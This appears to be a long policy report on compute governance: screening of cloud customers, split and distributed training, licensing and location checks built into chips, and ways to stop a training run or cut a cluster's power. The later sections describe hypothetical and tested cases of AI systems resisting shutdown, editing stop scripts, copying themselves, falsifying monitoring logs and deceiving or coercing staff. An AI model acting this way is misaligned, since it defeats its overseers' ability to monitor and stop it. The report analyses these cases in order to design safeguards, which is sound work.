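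Judge and Kashyap have no doubt that the system deters some crime. Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, find no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder, though they accept that the system helps the police. Nazzari and Reuter's position fits the evidence better, since most of what Judge and Kashyap cite concerns investigations rather than deterrence. If compute screening works in the same way, it will do more to help investigators trace a model to a customer than to stop a determined customer from using the machines.

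Most banks followed the reporting rules only after regulators began enforcing them. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators did not enforce the rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reports. It also led customers to split their cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, and Congress later made such splitting a crime.

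Written procedures do not ensure that a company monitors its customers. TD Bank's compliance programme looked adequate on paper, but the bank failed to monitor $18.3 trillion of transactions over ten years. In 2024 it pleaded guilty and faced more than $3 billion in penalties. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule for cloud providers relied heavily on written programmes and yearly certifications, so a provider could also have looked adequate on paper while failing in practice.

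In April 2026 the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, FinCEN, proposed to judge banks more by outcomes than by procedures and to punish only serious or systemic failures. This is reasonable, but it requires a way to measure outcomes. The Government Accountability Office found that the agencies did not collect the information needed to tell whether their work against illicit finance was effective.

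The records can also be leaked or stolen. In 2020 reporters obtained more than 2,500 FinCEN documents, mostly confidential reports from banks. A government file on who is training which model, on which machines and for how long would attract foreign spies as well as reporters.

### Test orders for the 1918 influenza virus

DNA synthesis companies make sequences to order and ship them to laboratories. They can compare each order with the sequences of known toxins and pathogens, and they can screen the buyer. Both checks are largely voluntary in most countries. American guidance has existed since 2010, but *Screening State of Play* notes that it is not binding, and the industry has mostly governed itself through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

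Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026), in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, tested 38 DNA synthesis providers. With law enforcement's knowledge, they ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people. In many cases they also ordered disguised fragments of the toxin ricin. Thirty-six providers shipped influenza fragments. Only one of the 36 asked for evidence that a third party had authorised the work, and it did so because it had detected ricin. It sent the influenza fragments without comment.

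Basic checks on the buyer should have raised questions. The researchers used a pseudonym with no publications in molecular biology, and the delivery address was the office of a nonprofit with no laboratory.

The experiment could not show which of the 36 companies missed the sequences and which recognised them but shipped the fragments anyway. Several members of the consortium told the researchers that they had recognised the sequences and shipped them because they were legal. They could not see what other companies had sent to the same customer, and they feared that if they delayed legal orders to ask questions, customers would go to a less careful competitor. Each fragment was also harmless on its own, and making an infectious virus from such DNA takes further skill.

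The results of a follow-up test are harder to excuse. Some weeks after law enforcement was due to speak to the providers, the researchers ordered undisguised influenza fragments from eight American firms outside the consortium. All eight shipped them without asking for authorisation.

According to UNMC, the screening practices in the main test date from October 2023, and the tools have improved since. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes SecureDNA, a free automated system that checks orders while protecting the customer's privacy. Its developers have used it to screen 67 million nucleotides, the units of DNA, from providers in the United States, Europe and China. Edison and colleagues propose using such a system to detect when a customer splits an order between companies, which no provider can detect alone.

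The rules have changed less, except in France. In 2024 France alerted providers that its law covered certain fragments. Edison and colleagues report that use of screening tools then "increased markedly" among companies serving French researchers, including some that had previously turned down free tools. They give no numbers, but the change fits the results for company-formation firms, which also screened better where the law required it. Even the French law would not have covered the fragments in the test.

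The United States tried to promote screening through the buyers. According to EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, the White House ordered a framework under which anyone spending federal research money could buy synthetic DNA only from providers that attested to following it. Buyers using private money had no such duty. The instruction was part of Biden's 2023 order on AI, which has since been revoked. In February 2026, AEI's *Competitive Compliance* still described screening as something many major companies choose to do, and argued for uniform standards.

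### Where compute is easier to screen, and where it is harder

Compute providers for frontier training have few customers, who stay a long time, so they can check each one far more thoroughly than a bank that opens thousands of accounts. They can also cut off a customer whose identity proves false after training has started, whereas a DNA synthesis company loses control of its product once it ships.

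Competition may also weaken screening less among compute providers than among DNA companies. When chips are scarce, a provider that turns a customer away can rent the machines to the next one in the queue, so it loses less than a DNA company would. This does not apply to a customer that fills a whole data centre, because the provider might not find another that size.

These advantages depend on a high threshold. The November export rule starts at only about 758 H100s, which many ordinary companies could afford to rent, and a shell company adds at most a few thousand dollars to the cost. At this level, the experiments on banks and formation firms are probably a good guide to what will happen. Fixed thresholds also tend to cover more people over time, in both banking and compute. Congress has never raised the $10,000 limit for cash reports, set in 1970, so inflation has made many more transactions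 reportable.

The contents of a compute order are harder to screen than those of a DNA order. A DNA company can read the whole order and compare it with a list of dangerous sequences, but a cloud provider normally sees only chips and hours, not code, and no comparable list of dangerous training runs exists. The provider is more like a bank, which sees the amount of a payment but often has to take the customer's word for its purpose. Identity checks are also less useful at the frontier, where most developers are famous companies that would pass any check.

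Shell companies make customer screening harder in all three fields. In 2009 the Thai authorities seized a plane carrying 35 tons of North Korean weapons to Iran. The company that had hired the plane had one director, Lu Zhang, who worked at a Burger King in Auckland and was paid fifteen dollars for each paper she signed for a company-formation firm. She was a real person, and she knew nothing about the weapons. A cloud provider that checked only a customer's directors, without asking who controlled the company or would receive the model, could likewise fail to identify its real customer.

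Intermediaries also complicate screening. Banks deal with agents who open accounts for other people's companies, much as cloud providers deal with resellers. A DNA company may check a laboratory thoroughly and still not know who will use the DNA after delivery. In each case the seller relies on an intermediary that is closer to the real customer and earns money from the sale.

Rules also vary from country to country. The DNA test did not include Chinese providers, which have an estimated 40% of the world market. For compute, the November export rule partly addresses this problem because it applies to American chips even when they are abroad.

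Stricter checks could also hurt honest customers. In the company experiment, firms more often ignored inquiries from customers with a terrorism profile, which costs less than investigating them. Banks sometimes close the accounts of whole groups of higher-risk clients for the same reason. A cloud provider could easily turn away all start-ups from certain countries without checking any of them, and this would look like careful screening in its records.

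### What a test of cloud providers would look like

It is unclear whether anyone has run an equivalent test on cloud providers. Egan and Heim recommend stress-testing a screening scheme with industry, but their paper reports no experiment. Heim and colleagues interviewed providers and learned only what the companies say they do, which is much less than the DNA and banking researchers learned by placing orders.

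A first stage could copy the company experiment. Researchers would set up several real companies, some with clear ownership and others with a chain of owners ending in a restricted country, and assign them to providers at random. Each company would request a quote for 100, 1,000 or 10,000 H100s. The researchers would record whether the provider asked who owned the company, what the company wanted to train and who would receive the model, and whether the provider checked the answers.

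A second stage would test monitoring. A company could say it was renting chips for climate simulations, train a small language model instead, and see whether the provider noticed. At $1.44 per chip-hour, 758 H100s would cost about $26,000 a day. A frontier-scale cluster of 100,000 would cost about $3.5 million a day, so most researchers testing at that scale would have to stop after getting a price quote.

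The small number of providers limits what such a test could measure. The Commerce Department counted 25 core American cloud providers in 2024. If each had a 22% chance of failing, anywhere from two to ten could easily fail, so the test could not show whether one kind of customer got through slightly more often than another. It could still reveal a failure as widespread as the one in DNA synthesis.

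The researchers would need the government's agreement, because a fake customer with apparent Chinese owners might trigger real export investigations. They should also share the results privately with the providers and then retest those providers. Edison and colleagues want governments to require regular tests of this kind for DNA companies by law, and a regulator could include the same requirement in a screening rule for compute.

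## Owned clusters, split training runs and controls built into chips

Customer screening works only if a developer rents enough chips from one cloud provider to cross a threshold. A developer can escape a duty on cloud providers by owning its cluster, splitting a run among several providers, or training across many distant sites that nobody recognises as one project. Some researchers therefore want to build the control into the chip, so that the chip checks for permission wherever it is and whoever owns it.

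### How much frontier compute developers rent

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Who owns most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Cloud providers |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Its parent, Google |
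| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Cloud providers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55 to 0.70 million | The company itself |

OpenAI and Anthropic together used 2.93 million of the 6.13 million H100-equivalents, so about 48% was rented. The share could be as low as 30%, if both renters were at the bottom of their ranges and the other three developers at the top, or as high as 64% in the opposite case. Meta also rents some capacity, which would raise the figure a little. A duty on cloud providers would therefore have reached roughly half of the compute at these five developers.

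The rented share has probably grown since then. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, around three times its 2025 budget, and SpaceX now rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. The rented share could shrink again if OpenAI and Anthropic buy their own chips, as both reportedly want to.

The owned half is easily large enough for frontier training. SpaceXAI had the smallest fleet of the five, yet its 615,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would reach 10^26 FLOP in under five days. No developer uses its whole fleet for one run, since much of it is used for inference and experiments, but even a tenth of SpaceXAI's chips would reach that total in about seven weeks.

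### When the operator is its own customer

When Meta trains on its own chips, customer screening becomes self-reporting, because the only useful question is what Meta will train, and its own employees both ask and answer it. Lawmakers would do better to require companies to tell the government before they start a large run on their own machines.

The government could then compare the report with evidence from outside the company. A power supplier knows how much electricity the site draws, and a chip maker knows how many chips it sold. Even Google, which designs its own chips, relies on outside manufacturers, which have records of how many they supplied. However, none of these suppliers knows what the chips are computing.

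A company could also have its data-centre staff report to different managers from the AI developers, and keep logs that the developers cannot alter. Banks have compliance departments for the same reason, although TD Bank failed to monitor its customers despite having one.

If a developer owns its chips but rents the building, the landlord is an independent party. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that in April 2026 a Malaysian landlord ended its contract with Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer under US investigation for suspected chip diversion, and reallocated 68.4 megawatts of capacity. At the average efficiency of the world's AI chips, that is enough power for nearly 100,000 H100-equivalents. A landlord can therefore evict a large operator, but it knows far less about its tenant's work than a cloud provider knows about its customers' work, and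 the tenant can take its chips elsewhere. Google and Meta own many of their buildings, so a duty on landlords would miss much of their compute.

SpaceX, which rents computing capacity to Anthropic, can check on Anthropic independently, but it also develops AI and might gain from interrupting a rival's training. A shutdown rule for such an operator would need to state clear grounds for a stop and give the customer a quick way to challenge it.

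### Dividing a run between providers

Suppose a developer rents 20,000 H100s from one provider. Their combined peak speed is 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second, a fifth of the cluster threshold in both the 2023 executive order and California's bill. At 40% utilisation, they complete 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second and take about 145 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. The cluster is too small to report, but a provider that keeps a running total of each customer's compute would still see this customer reach 10^26 FLOP.

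If the developer instead rented five such clusters from five providers, and communication between the sites caused no delay, the run would take about 29 days. Each provider would count only 2 × 10^25 operations, or 20% of the threshold, so none would issue even the 50% warning in Egan and Heim's scheme. The developer would pay each provider about $20 million in a month, at $1.44 per chip-hour, and no provider would have a duty to ask what the computing was for.

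The developer's legal duties would not change, because laws such as California's SB 53 count all the operations that go into a model, wherever they take place. But there would no longer be an independent record from a provider to contradict a developer that reported nothing.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls splitting training runs "compute structuring", after the splitting of cash deposits that Congress made a crime. Lawmakers could ban compute structuring too. An aggregation rule would count all the compute a developer uses for one model, across all providers and accounts, and require the developer to declare the total to each provider. A false declaration would be an offence that investigators could prove from contracts and payments. The rule would have to specify whether early experiments count towards the total.

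Lower thresholds would also make splitting harder. With a threshold of 10^25 operations per customer, all five providers in the example would have to check the developer, and avoiding the checks would take at least 11 providers. If a developer divided 10^26 operations evenly among all 25 core American cloud providers, each would supply 4 × 10^24, so a threshold just below that would catch any such run that used only those companies. But 4 × 10^24 operations cost about $4 million, which many ordinary businesses spend on AI. A developer could also avoid the checks by posing as several customers of one provider or by renting abroad.

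Information sharing would let providers keep a higher threshold for full checks. Each provider could send short reports to one government office, which would add them up, instead of exchanging customer lists, which competition law may restrict. If reporting began at 10^25, the office would receive five reports naming the same owner. The reports would have to arrive quickly, because a monthly report on a 29-day run could arrive after the run had finished. If the developer used five shell companies, the office would find the link only if the providers had traced the owners correctly.

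### Training across distant sites

Communication between sites can slow a training run. In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates to the model's weights after every step, so developers put them in one building with very fast links. A family of methods called DiLoCo reduces this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps on its share of the data, and the sites then average their changes. They can also compress what they send.

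*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes Covenant-72B as the largest published run of this kind. The model has 72.7 billion weights. At two bytes each, a full update is about 145 gigabytes and would take more than three hours to send over a 100-megabit connection. Covenant's developers compressed their updates 146-fold, which would cut the sending time to about 80 seconds.

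In 2025 the largest such models were much smaller. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites start-ups that had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Covenant-72B had about seven times as many, but its training used far less compute than frontier runs do, according to the figures that Rahman collects:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
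|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7 |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 79 |
| GPT-5 (estimate) | 6.6 × 10^25 | 138 |

A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could do Covenant's whole computation in three hours and twenty minutes. The model matched Llama-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, so the project was about three years behind the big laboratories. Its computation was still well above the 10^23 FLOP at which the 2023 executive order required reports on biological models.

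Covenant lost little efficiency. Its machines spent 94.5% of their time computing, and compression barely affected quality. Losses grow when many more sites take part, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges and their average is worse than the model one cluster would have produced with the same number of operations. Rahman multiplies the total operations by a factor for each kind of loss. In his larger examples, infrequent exchanges reduce useful compute by 2 to 10%, compression by about 1%, and drift by 10 to 85%.

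Rahman's simulations suggest that a well-funded developer could exceed every current compute threshold using only clusters too small for any proposed registration rule, though the cost rises steeply near the frontier. This is a good reason not to rely on cluster size alone, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could secretly keep up with the leading laboratories, because Rahman fitted his main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and at most 16 billion parameters, then extended them to up to 250 times as many copies. He also assumes that the developer has enough fresh data and would risk discovery for up to two years.

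In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish between two kinds of training that people often confuse. In distributed training, one developer uses several clusters. In decentralised training, many contributors each supply some of the machines. The difference matters for a shutdown duty because a distributed run has a developer that can receive an order, while a decentralised run may have nobody who controls all the machines.

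Even with a single developer, stopping one site may not stop the run. Google researchers published a version of DiLoCo in 2026 that continues training when some of the hardware fails. If an authority cut off one of the five sites in the earlier example at the start of the run, training could continue at four-fifths of its speed and finish in 36 days rather than 29. To stop the run, the authority would need to reach all five providers at about the same time.

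Developers also have innocent reasons to split training across sites. A single site may not get enough electricity, and Rahman cites a proposal to connect 23 large data centres with 4,800 kilometres of fibre to form one training system. A provider cannot treat traffic between sites as a sign of evasion if the best-known developers produce it too.

### Finding a run that nobody has reported

Most proposals for dealing with distributed training amount to counting chips rather than clusters. Distributed runs waste some of their compute, so they need more chips in total than a single cluster would. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls to remain useful. A registry of who owns which chips would help for the same reason.

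*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, because a site with little memory cannot hold a large model. Rahman would set the limit at 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, and estimates that this would raise the cost of a secret run of 10^25 FLOP by about half. Typical research workstations would stay below the limit. If that proved too weak, governments could lower the limit on cluster size, though *The Closing Window* acknowledges that this would make monitoring harder and more intrusive.

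*The Closing Window* raises the option of asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic patterns, but warns that a competent developer might get around this. Rahman expects this monitoring to fail and would rely on informants, because a project with hundreds of sites needs many people to install and maintain the machines, and any of them could report it. He points to the US securities regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting penalty, and to the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a Senate-passed bill that would create a similar scheme for chip exports.

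*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats Mueller as the strongest sceptic. He argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control of computing in general. He is largely right about small clusters, because a government that wanted to know about every group of 16 chips would have to inspect universities, small firms and perhaps some homes. His argument is less convincing at the frontier, where a training run needs the equivalent of tens of thousands of chips for months and five companies own most of the world's supply.

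### How a chip would check its licence

Offline licensing would make a chip stop unless it had recent permission to run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computation. When the chip has used that amount, it shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another licence.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, works out how to build this into the circuits of a chip:

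1. When the chip is switched on, its allowance is zero and it cannot do useful work.
2. It generates a long random number, and its owner sends that number to whoever issues licences.
3. The issuer uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which the manufacturer has wired into it, and increases its allowance.
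5. Each operation reduces the allowance. At zero, the chip stops.

The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. The public key can check signatures but not produce them, so a thief who took the chip apart would find nothing to forge licences with. The chip stops by default because an off signal might never reach it in an unknown building without an internet connection.

Petrie would spread thousands of copies of this circuit across each chip and give each copy control of a small but essential function, so that disabling one copy would achieve nothing. Each copy needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 copies would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The design is meant to stop the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, including by a secret project with a billion dollars. Petrie treats a government with its own chip engineers as a harder opponent.

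Licences would cover all three ways around a duty on cloud providers. Meta would need them for its own chips, and a developer using 100,000 chips would need them for every chip, whether it spread them across five providers or hundreds of sites. But the check shows only that a chip has permission, not what it is computing or for whom. To stop one developer's run, the issuer would have to know which chips that developer was using, and for rented chips that information would still come from customer screening.

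A stop would also take effect only when the current licences ran out. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection does not shut down a data centre. But Meta's Prometheus site could pass 10^26 FLOP in just under four days. If it received week-long licences on the first day, a run could pass the threshold before a refusal to renew them had any effect. Shorter licences would stop a run sooner, but a brief fault at the issuer would then shut down every chip that depended on it. In one of Petrie's calculations, a million chips with 1,000 circuits each, and two licences a day per circuit, would need about 23,000 licences a second.

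### What engineers have built

Petrie's embedded off-switch is a design, and no chip on sale contains it. An earlier version, described in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), would put the licence check in firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Existing chips could support it within about a year if they can verify their firmware, block older versions and store data securely. Attackers with expensive equipment might defeat it on single chips but would struggle to do so reliably on thousands. Rahman adds that chips without suitable firmware cannot receive such controls later, so many chips already in data centres would remain outside the system until they wore out.

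Location verification is much further along. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which returns a reply that proves its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the server were in Kuala Lumpur, such a reply would rule out mainland China. A smuggler can make a chip appear farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot speed the reply up. A slow reply doesn't show that a chip has been moved, because network congestion can also cause one.

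Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research that fewer than 500 servers could cover the world with good accuracy. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years, a tiny sum compared with the value of the chips. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that the method can't track a chip that is switched off in a crate or warehouse. IAPS proposes using it as a first alarm, followed by a video call or a visit, and warns that a smuggler could fake the video with AI.

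Nvidia already offers part of such a system for its chips. Its Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in December 2025, runs on a customer's servers and reports the chips' condition, identity and location. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says the software only reads data and covers more than 100,000 chips. That is probably 1 or 2% of the world's AI compute.

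Until November 2026 the software was largely voluntary, although Nvidia reportedly required it of Southeast Asian providers that wanted official partner status. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the software at all "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States, but gave no starting date, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). A customer that intends to smuggle chips can choose not to install the software, so Nvidia would have to treat missing data as a warning and send someone to inspect the site.

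Location checks don't identify who is using a chip. A chip can be at the location listed in its export papers while a restricted company rents it from abroad, or while its lawful owner trains a model without reporting the training run. Location checks would help against secret distributed training only if most chips had them. Investigators could then find the sites or notice that a large group of chips had stopped responding.

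### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require location checks on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports. Eastland reported on 3 December that the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill. The act will become law only if Congress passes that bill and the president signs it.

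The requirement is looser than the word "tracking" suggests. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the draft would accept site inspections, company statements or signals from the chip. Signals are the hardest of these to evade, and Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) cites a September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research institute, that found they are also the cheapest. If the Commerce Department accepts company statements alone, the law will add little to the paperwork that smugglers already falsify. Chip makers would also have to tell the government when they suspect that chips have reached a prohibited user, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

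The act would not let anyone turn a chip off. Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist and one of its sponsors, told Reuters in 2025 that he also wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, but the draft left this out. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft prohibits features that could weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process, and leaves more invasive controls to a later study.

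The industry's main argument against the act was that it might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, objects that trade groups want the technology proven at global scale before anyone may deploy it at that scale. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence has considerably weakened the claim that the requirements are infeasible, at least for newer chips.

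### Nvidia's security objection

Nvidia also objects that an off switch built into chips for regulators would give hackers and hostile governments something to attack. This is a serious objection to licensing. Petrie acknowledges that someone who stole the issuer's keys could approve any chip, and that someone who destroyed every copy of the keys could permanently disable all the chips that relied on them. He would keep backups in several places, require several parties to sign each licence and use different keys for different batches of chips. These measures would help, but keeping more backups to guard against loss also creates more copies that could be stolen.

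A European data centre whose chips needed daily approval from Washington could also lose the use of them in a trade dispute, even if nobody hacked them. Some foreign buyers would probably prefer chips without a switch, even if they were slower. But licensing could also open markets. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* argues that a chip its seller can stop might be legal to sell to customers who can't buy one now.

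The objection is much weaker against location checks. Software that reports a chip's location may reveal things a data centre's owner would rather keep private, but unlike Petrie's licences, it can't stop the chip from working. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor and make each processor verify its licence before connecting, so Congress may soon have to decide who would hold the keys.

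## Stopping a cluster: from cancelled job to cut power

Unless chips check for a licence themselves, somebody at the developer, the data centre or the power company has to stop a training run. The German broadcaster DW explains that an AI "kill switch" would disable or throttle several technical processes and would not be a physical switch. Powerful models run on many computers at once, so there is "no single plug to pull" (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). There are at least five places to intervene, and the choice affects how much work the developer loses and who else loses service.

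### Five ways to stop a training run

The times in this table are rough. They assume that whoever acts already has the authority and knows which machines to stop.

| Action | Who acts | How fast | What the run loses | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the job | Developer or compute operator | Seconds to minutes | Little, if the program saves first | Saved weights, data, accounts |
| Revoke credentials | Developer or cloud provider | Minutes, but a job may keep running | Nothing at first | Saved weights, perhaps the run itself |
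| Isolate the network | Compute operator | Minutes | Depends on which links the operator cuts | Saved weights |
| Power down the machines | Compute operator | Minutes | All work since the last save | Saved weights |
| Disconnect the site | Utility or grid operator | Minutes to act, perhaps days to get authority | Nothing while backup power lasts | Saved weights |

A program called a scheduler assigns machines to jobs. When someone cancels a job, the scheduler typically signals the training program to exit, waits briefly, and then ends it by force. A well-written program uses the wait to save a checkpoint, a set of files containing the weights and anything else needed to resume the run. The developer can restart the job with one command, so it stays stopped only if the developer wants to stop or the operator also blocks the developer's access.

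Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that people and programs use to reach machines and files. Without them a developer cannot start a new job. But programs often check credentials only when they open a connection, so a job that is already running may continue until the storage system blocks it from saving a checkpoint.

A cluster has links to the outside world and much faster links between its own machines. If the operator cuts only the outside links, nobody can copy the weights out over the network, but an ordinary training run continues because nearly all of its traffic stays inside the site. If the operator cuts the internal links, the chips can no longer exchange updates and the run fails within minutes. When a run is spread over several sites, cutting one site's outside links removes only that site from the run.

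An operator can power down the machines through the management controller, a small separate computer in most data-centre servers that can switch the server off even when its main system no longer responds. Switching a server off also clears its chips' memory, including evidence investigators might want.

Such a stop usually destroys little work. Suppose a run on 100,000 H100s saves a checkpoint every hour. At $1.44 per chip-hour, a sudden stop then destroys $72,000 of work on average (half an hour) and $144,000 at most (an hour). Leaving the same chips idle for a week costs about $24 million. Hardware failures regularly interrupt runs of this size, so developers have already built their software to resume.

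The saved weights survive all five kinds of stop, because disks keep their contents without power. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. That fits on a single drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy it in about 27 minutes. The full checkpoint is several times larger, but running the model requires only the weights. An operator worried about theft should therefore cut outside network connections before cancelling the job.

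### The six-step ladder

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, asked whether American authorities could stop an out-of-control AI system by cutting its electricity. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do it quickly within the law. Their paper concerns sites that serve finished models to users, and it treats a power cut as the last of six steps:

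| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection and revoked credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The system holds credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
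| 4. Shutdown of the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, the building's operator | Officials must reach many private parties and cannot miss one path, and their legal powers are untested or ill-suited |
| 6. Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system reaches compute abroad |

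Officials would need the sixth step only if the others failed. Colgan and colleagues give four ways this could happen: the developer refuses to act, the developer is unable to act, the AI system has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against the company, or people cannot agree quickly enough that they have lost control. They add that a capable system could cause all four, for example by deceiving the staff who would otherwise order a shutdown. The failures are therefore less independent than they look, and multiplying four small probabilities would greatly understate the danger.

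Their example is a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, fine-tunes it for commercial hacking work and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, which many companies share. The system breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and sends false logs to the firm so that the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer has no control over the fine-tuned copy. Revoking credentials doesn't stop the system either, because nobody has a full list of the accounts it has created.

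Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderately dangerous system because they expect officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation. The example also shows how much depends on the fourth step. The data-centre operator could switch off the leased machines within minutes without affecting its other tenants. If it hesitated, the most likely reason would be fear of a lawsuit from the customer. A law could require operators to obey a valid order and protect them from claims when they do, but SB 1047 did neither. Such a law would probably achieve more than a new power over the electricity supply.

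### Switches that the model cannot reach

In controlled tests, models have sometimes interfered with instructions to shut them down. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives this as one reason for more planning for the period after control fails. Cancelling a job relies on software that may run on the same machines as the model. A model with enough access could edit the script that stops it, start a second copy of itself or restart the job under another account.

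A management controller on a separate network, or a circuit breaker that somebody opens by hand, avoids much of this problem. Neither depends on files on the system's own machine, so the system cannot interfere by editing them. It would have to break into a second system that the operator keeps separate. This protection disappears if an administrator can reach both from one laptop with one password, so the separation needs testing.

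Even cutting power at the breaker depends on a person. Colgan and colleagues point out that an AI system could persuade or coerce that person, or falsify the monitoring so that nobody sees a reason to act. Protecting the breaker does not help if the operator relies on the system's own logs to decide when to use it. The operator should also have measurements from other sources, such as the network equipment and the power meters.

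### Backup power

The white paper identifies five reasons an order to cut the power could fail, including the difficulty of finding the hardware, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainty. The evidence on backup power includes two recent events in which data centres kept running after they lost their grid connection.

These are probably two incidents in Virginia that alchristie's *The Tail Wagging the Dog* relays from the Wall Street Journal. In July 2024 a high-voltage line failed, and about 70 data centres switched to backup power. In February 2025 another line malfunctioned, and about 40 data centres, which together had been drawing as much electricity as more than a million homes, did the same. The sites switched automatically, without anyone ordering them to. Their equipment monitors the supply and, when it detects a disturbance, moves the site to backup power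 until the grid is stable. It would presumably do the same if a utility cut the connection on government orders.

Batteries usually carry the load while the generators start, and the generators can run for as long as the operator can get fuel. Officials might not know how long that is. E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* reports that a working group at NERC, which sets reliability standards for the grid, found that some data centres share too little information about their shifts to backup power.

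Some of the largest new sites may have no grid connection to cut. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) cites a report that Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt gas-powered site in West Texas, about 30 miles from a similar project of roughly 2 gigawatts by Microsoft and Chevron. To cut the power there, officials would have to stop the gas supply or get the owner to shut down its generators, and an owner willing to do that could turn off the computers instead. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in on-site gas turbines. It also cites an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that data centres would need up to 58% of their power from alternative sources to keep expanding at the current rate without drawing more from the grid. If companies build close to that much alternative supply, disconnecting sites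 from the grid will become less useful as a way to stop a cluster.

### What electricity law allows

Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) describes the obstacle to cutting power as mainly legal. Utilities have the equipment to disconnect a customer, and grid operators order them to cut power as a last resort when demand exceeds supply. But the rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting a customer on the grounds that its computers are harming people far away.

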